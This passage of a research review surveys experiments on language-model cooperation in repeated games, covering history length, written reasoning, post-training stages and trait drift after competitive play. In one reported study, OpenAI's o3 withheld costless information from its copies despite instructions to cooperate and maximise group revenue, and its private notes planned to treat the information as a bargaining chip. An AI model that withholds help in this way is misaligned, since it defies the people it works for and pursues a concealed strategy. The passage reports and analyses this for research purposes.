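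Liu and colleagues tested this explanation in the trust game by keeping the history at 80 rounds but replacing 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation largely recovered, so the models were reacting to what the history contained, not just to its length. As the history grew, the models' explanations didn't show much more suspicion, but they mentioned trust and mutual benefit less often.

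Written reasoning generally made the decline worse. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 100% of the time with an 80-round history when it gave only its choice, and 7% of the time when it had to reason first. This gap isn't typical, because the researchers picked the game with the largest gap for each model. The models often used their reasoning to list past defections, which may have made it easier to justify another. GPT-4o also cooperated less with reasoning than without it in the one-shot public goods game.

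The same model can behave very differently in another experiment. Llama 3.3 70B almost always cooperated in this prisoner's dilemma when it could see any past rounds. In Affonso's games, it cooperated only 14% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 22% of the time after its partner had defected, so neither experiment alone would be a safe guide to its disposition.

Liu and colleagues also found that training a model on one game could make it more cooperative in others. They trained Mistral 7B, a small model, on written reasoning about long-term benefits in the public goods game. The table shows how often it then cooperated when it had an 80-round history.

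| Game | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods game | 50% | 100% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85% | 100% |
| Trust game | 35% | 100% |
| Traveler's dilemma | 17% | 96% |

The researchers chose the training examples for their forward-looking style, regardless of the choices they led to, but 98% of the examples ended in cooperation. Mistral may therefore have learned a general preference for the cooperative option rather than a way of thinking. It can't simply have learned to repeat a label, because the cooperative options had different labels in the other games. Either way, the result is a cooperative counterpart to Kimi's, since a small amount of training in one kind of game changed behaviour in games that the training didn't include.

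### How post-training affects cooperation

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which produces a base model. In post-training, they fine-tune it on examples of good answers, then usually train it further on people's preferences or some other measure of quality. *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared all three stages in seven families of small open models, with each model playing copies of itself for 200 rounds.

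| Stage | Change in cooperation when models see 40 past rounds instead of 2 |
|---|---|
| Base model | −1 point |
| After training on example answers | −8 points |
| After preference or reward training | −11 points |

Those figures are averages over six games. Cooperation fell after both kinds of post-training in all seven families, but it rose slightly in five of the seven base models. Most of the added decline appeared after training on example answers, so the later preference training can't be the main cause.

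With 40 visible rounds, post-trained models were also less cooperative overall. In a three-player prisoner's dilemma, base models cooperated about 54% of the time, compared with about 14% after training on example answers and 10% after the final stage. Post-training may have taught these models to play the game more seriously rather than to care less about the other players. The base models cooperated at almost exactly the same rate however much their cooperation benefited the others, and a model that chose between two options almost at random would also cooperate about half the time.

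When models made a single decision in a public goods game, those that had completed preference or reward training contributed about 9 percentage points more often than those trained only on example answers. Over 200 rounds, this difference disappeared. Such training might therefore make a model appear more generous in a one-shot test without making it a more reliable partner.

The researchers also gave models identical records of past play, but told some that the current round was the last and others that there was a 99% chance of another. Average contributions to the public good were almost the same, at 74% in the last round and 73% otherwise. Unlike Gemini 3 Pro, these small models mostly weren't cooperating to protect future gains. But seeing past records lowered their contributions even in a final round, when they could no longer influence the other players.

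These changes are not necessarily permanent. In one model family studied across seven stages of training, a late stage that taught the model to follow instructions better also made it more cooperative again, both in single decisions and in repeated play.

### Answers to questions after a game

Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, looked for effects outside the game. In each of five rounds, three players talked and then chose whether to cooperate. Before and after the game, the researchers asked one player whether it agreed with statements about traits such as agreeableness. They told this player only that it was a competitive game player. In some games, the other two players had the same instructions. In others, one was told to value other people's well-being and the other to win by any means, including lies.

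The table shows the change in percentage points, first with similar partners and then with the mixed pair.

| Model | Agreeableness | Belief that the ends justify the means |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −17, −32 | +10, +31 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −9, −15 | +19, +28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +4, +3 | −7, −7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0, 0 | −3, −2 |

A few rounds of competition changed how two of the four models answered questions unrelated to the game, and the change was larger when the partner was ruthless. The other two models changed little or became slightly less ruthless. So playing such games doesn't reliably make models antisocial.

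The models answered the questions at the end of the same conversation, with the record of the game still in their context, so Llama may still have been playing the competitive character it had played for five rounds. A new conversation would start without that record, and Chang and colleagues did not train the models, so there is no reason to expect the change to last. Most of the antisocial changes shrank or disappeared when the models were reminded, during the game, of kind statements they had agreed with beforehand.

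### Withholding help that costs nothing

A model that has become generally uncooperative should sometimes refuse to help even when it loses nothing by helping. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested eight models in a setting with no dilemma. Ten copies of a model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each needed several pieces of information held by other copies. Sending a piece carried no penalty, and the sender kept it too. Every copy had instructions to maximise the group's total revenue and to cooperate.

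The situation is like Ben asking Ana for the weather forecast. The cost *c* is zero, so the threshold *c*/*b* is also zero, and Ana should answer if she cares about Ben at all. Even a completely selfish Ana has no reason to refuse unless she hopes to get something in return. The models also had explicit instructions to value one another's revenue as much as their own.

Perfect cooperation would have completed about 204 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% of that number and Claude Sonnet 4 65%, but OpenAI's o3 completed only 17%. To find out why, the researchers automated one half of the work at a time. In one version, software requested all the information each copy needed, and the model decided whether to share what others requested. In the other, software shared everything on request, and the model only requested information and submitted finished tasks.

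| Model | Does everything itself | Software makes the requests | Software does the sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

The last three models could do the work almost perfectly when they didn't have to share, so Yadav and colleagues conclude that the models were unwilling to help. Their conclusion is convincing for o3, because 39% of its private notes contained plans to withhold information or bargain with it, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. In one note, o3 described information as "a great bargaining chip".

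The evidence that o3-mini was unwilling to share is weaker. When software didn't make the requests, o3-mini answered 95% of them and completed three times as many tasks as when software did. A model that was unwilling to share shouldn't do worse when its partners ask more efficiently. The large number of automatic requests may have changed how it behaved.

Small changes to the setting greatly increased the number of tasks completed. When senders received a bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece of information they shared, o3 completed nearly three times as many tasks. A simple list of rules, which included sending information to anyone who asked, raised o3's output by 83% and doubled GPT-5-mini's without changing the payoffs. Since o3 held back less when it received a bonus or explicit instructions, it seems to have treated the shared project as a market rather than been determined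 to harm the group.

This is the clearest case of uncooperative behaviour that the payoffs don't justify. But the researchers didn't test o3 before and after any particular training, so they can't say where its habit of bargaining came from. More capable models didn't generally share less, and general ability had almost no relationship with performance across the eight models.

### Testing for a lost disposition

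To show that strategic training had destroyed a cooperative disposition, researchers would first need a model that had one. They would then have to test it before and after the training, and compare it with another copy given an equal amount of unrelated training. Without that second copy, they might mistake a general effect of further training for an effect of learning to defect.

The tests would also have to separate several things that training might change. One useful test is a one-way gift, as in the dictator game, except that the model gives up 1 so that someone else gains 2. Researchers could describe the gift either in numbers alone or as an everyday request. The table shows possible results for a model that used to cooperate with its copy and make such gifts.

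| What the training changed | Cooperation with a copy | Gift described in numbers | Gift described as an everyday request |
|---|---|---|---|
| It now follows CDT instead of EDT, but cares as much as before | May fall | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| It cares less about others | May fall | Falls | Falls |
| It now picks the highest payoff for itself when it sees numbers | Falls | Falls | Unchanged |

Kimi's results fill in only the first column, so they fit all three rows. By varying how much the other person gains, researchers could also estimate *K* and see whether it had fallen. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) shows that training can produce measurable changes of this kind. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on a small set of choices, either from a purely self-interested player or from one that also gave weight to morality, substantially shifted the preferences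 estimated from the model's later choices. Those choices didn't always fit the model's stated beliefs, however.

The tests should also include new conversations and tasks that don't look like games. Situations where the model can help without giving anything up are especially informative, since a model that has only learned the dominance argument has no reason to withhold that help. Researchers would need to check that the model understood each situation. They should then repeat the tests after further ordinary training to see whether the change lasts.
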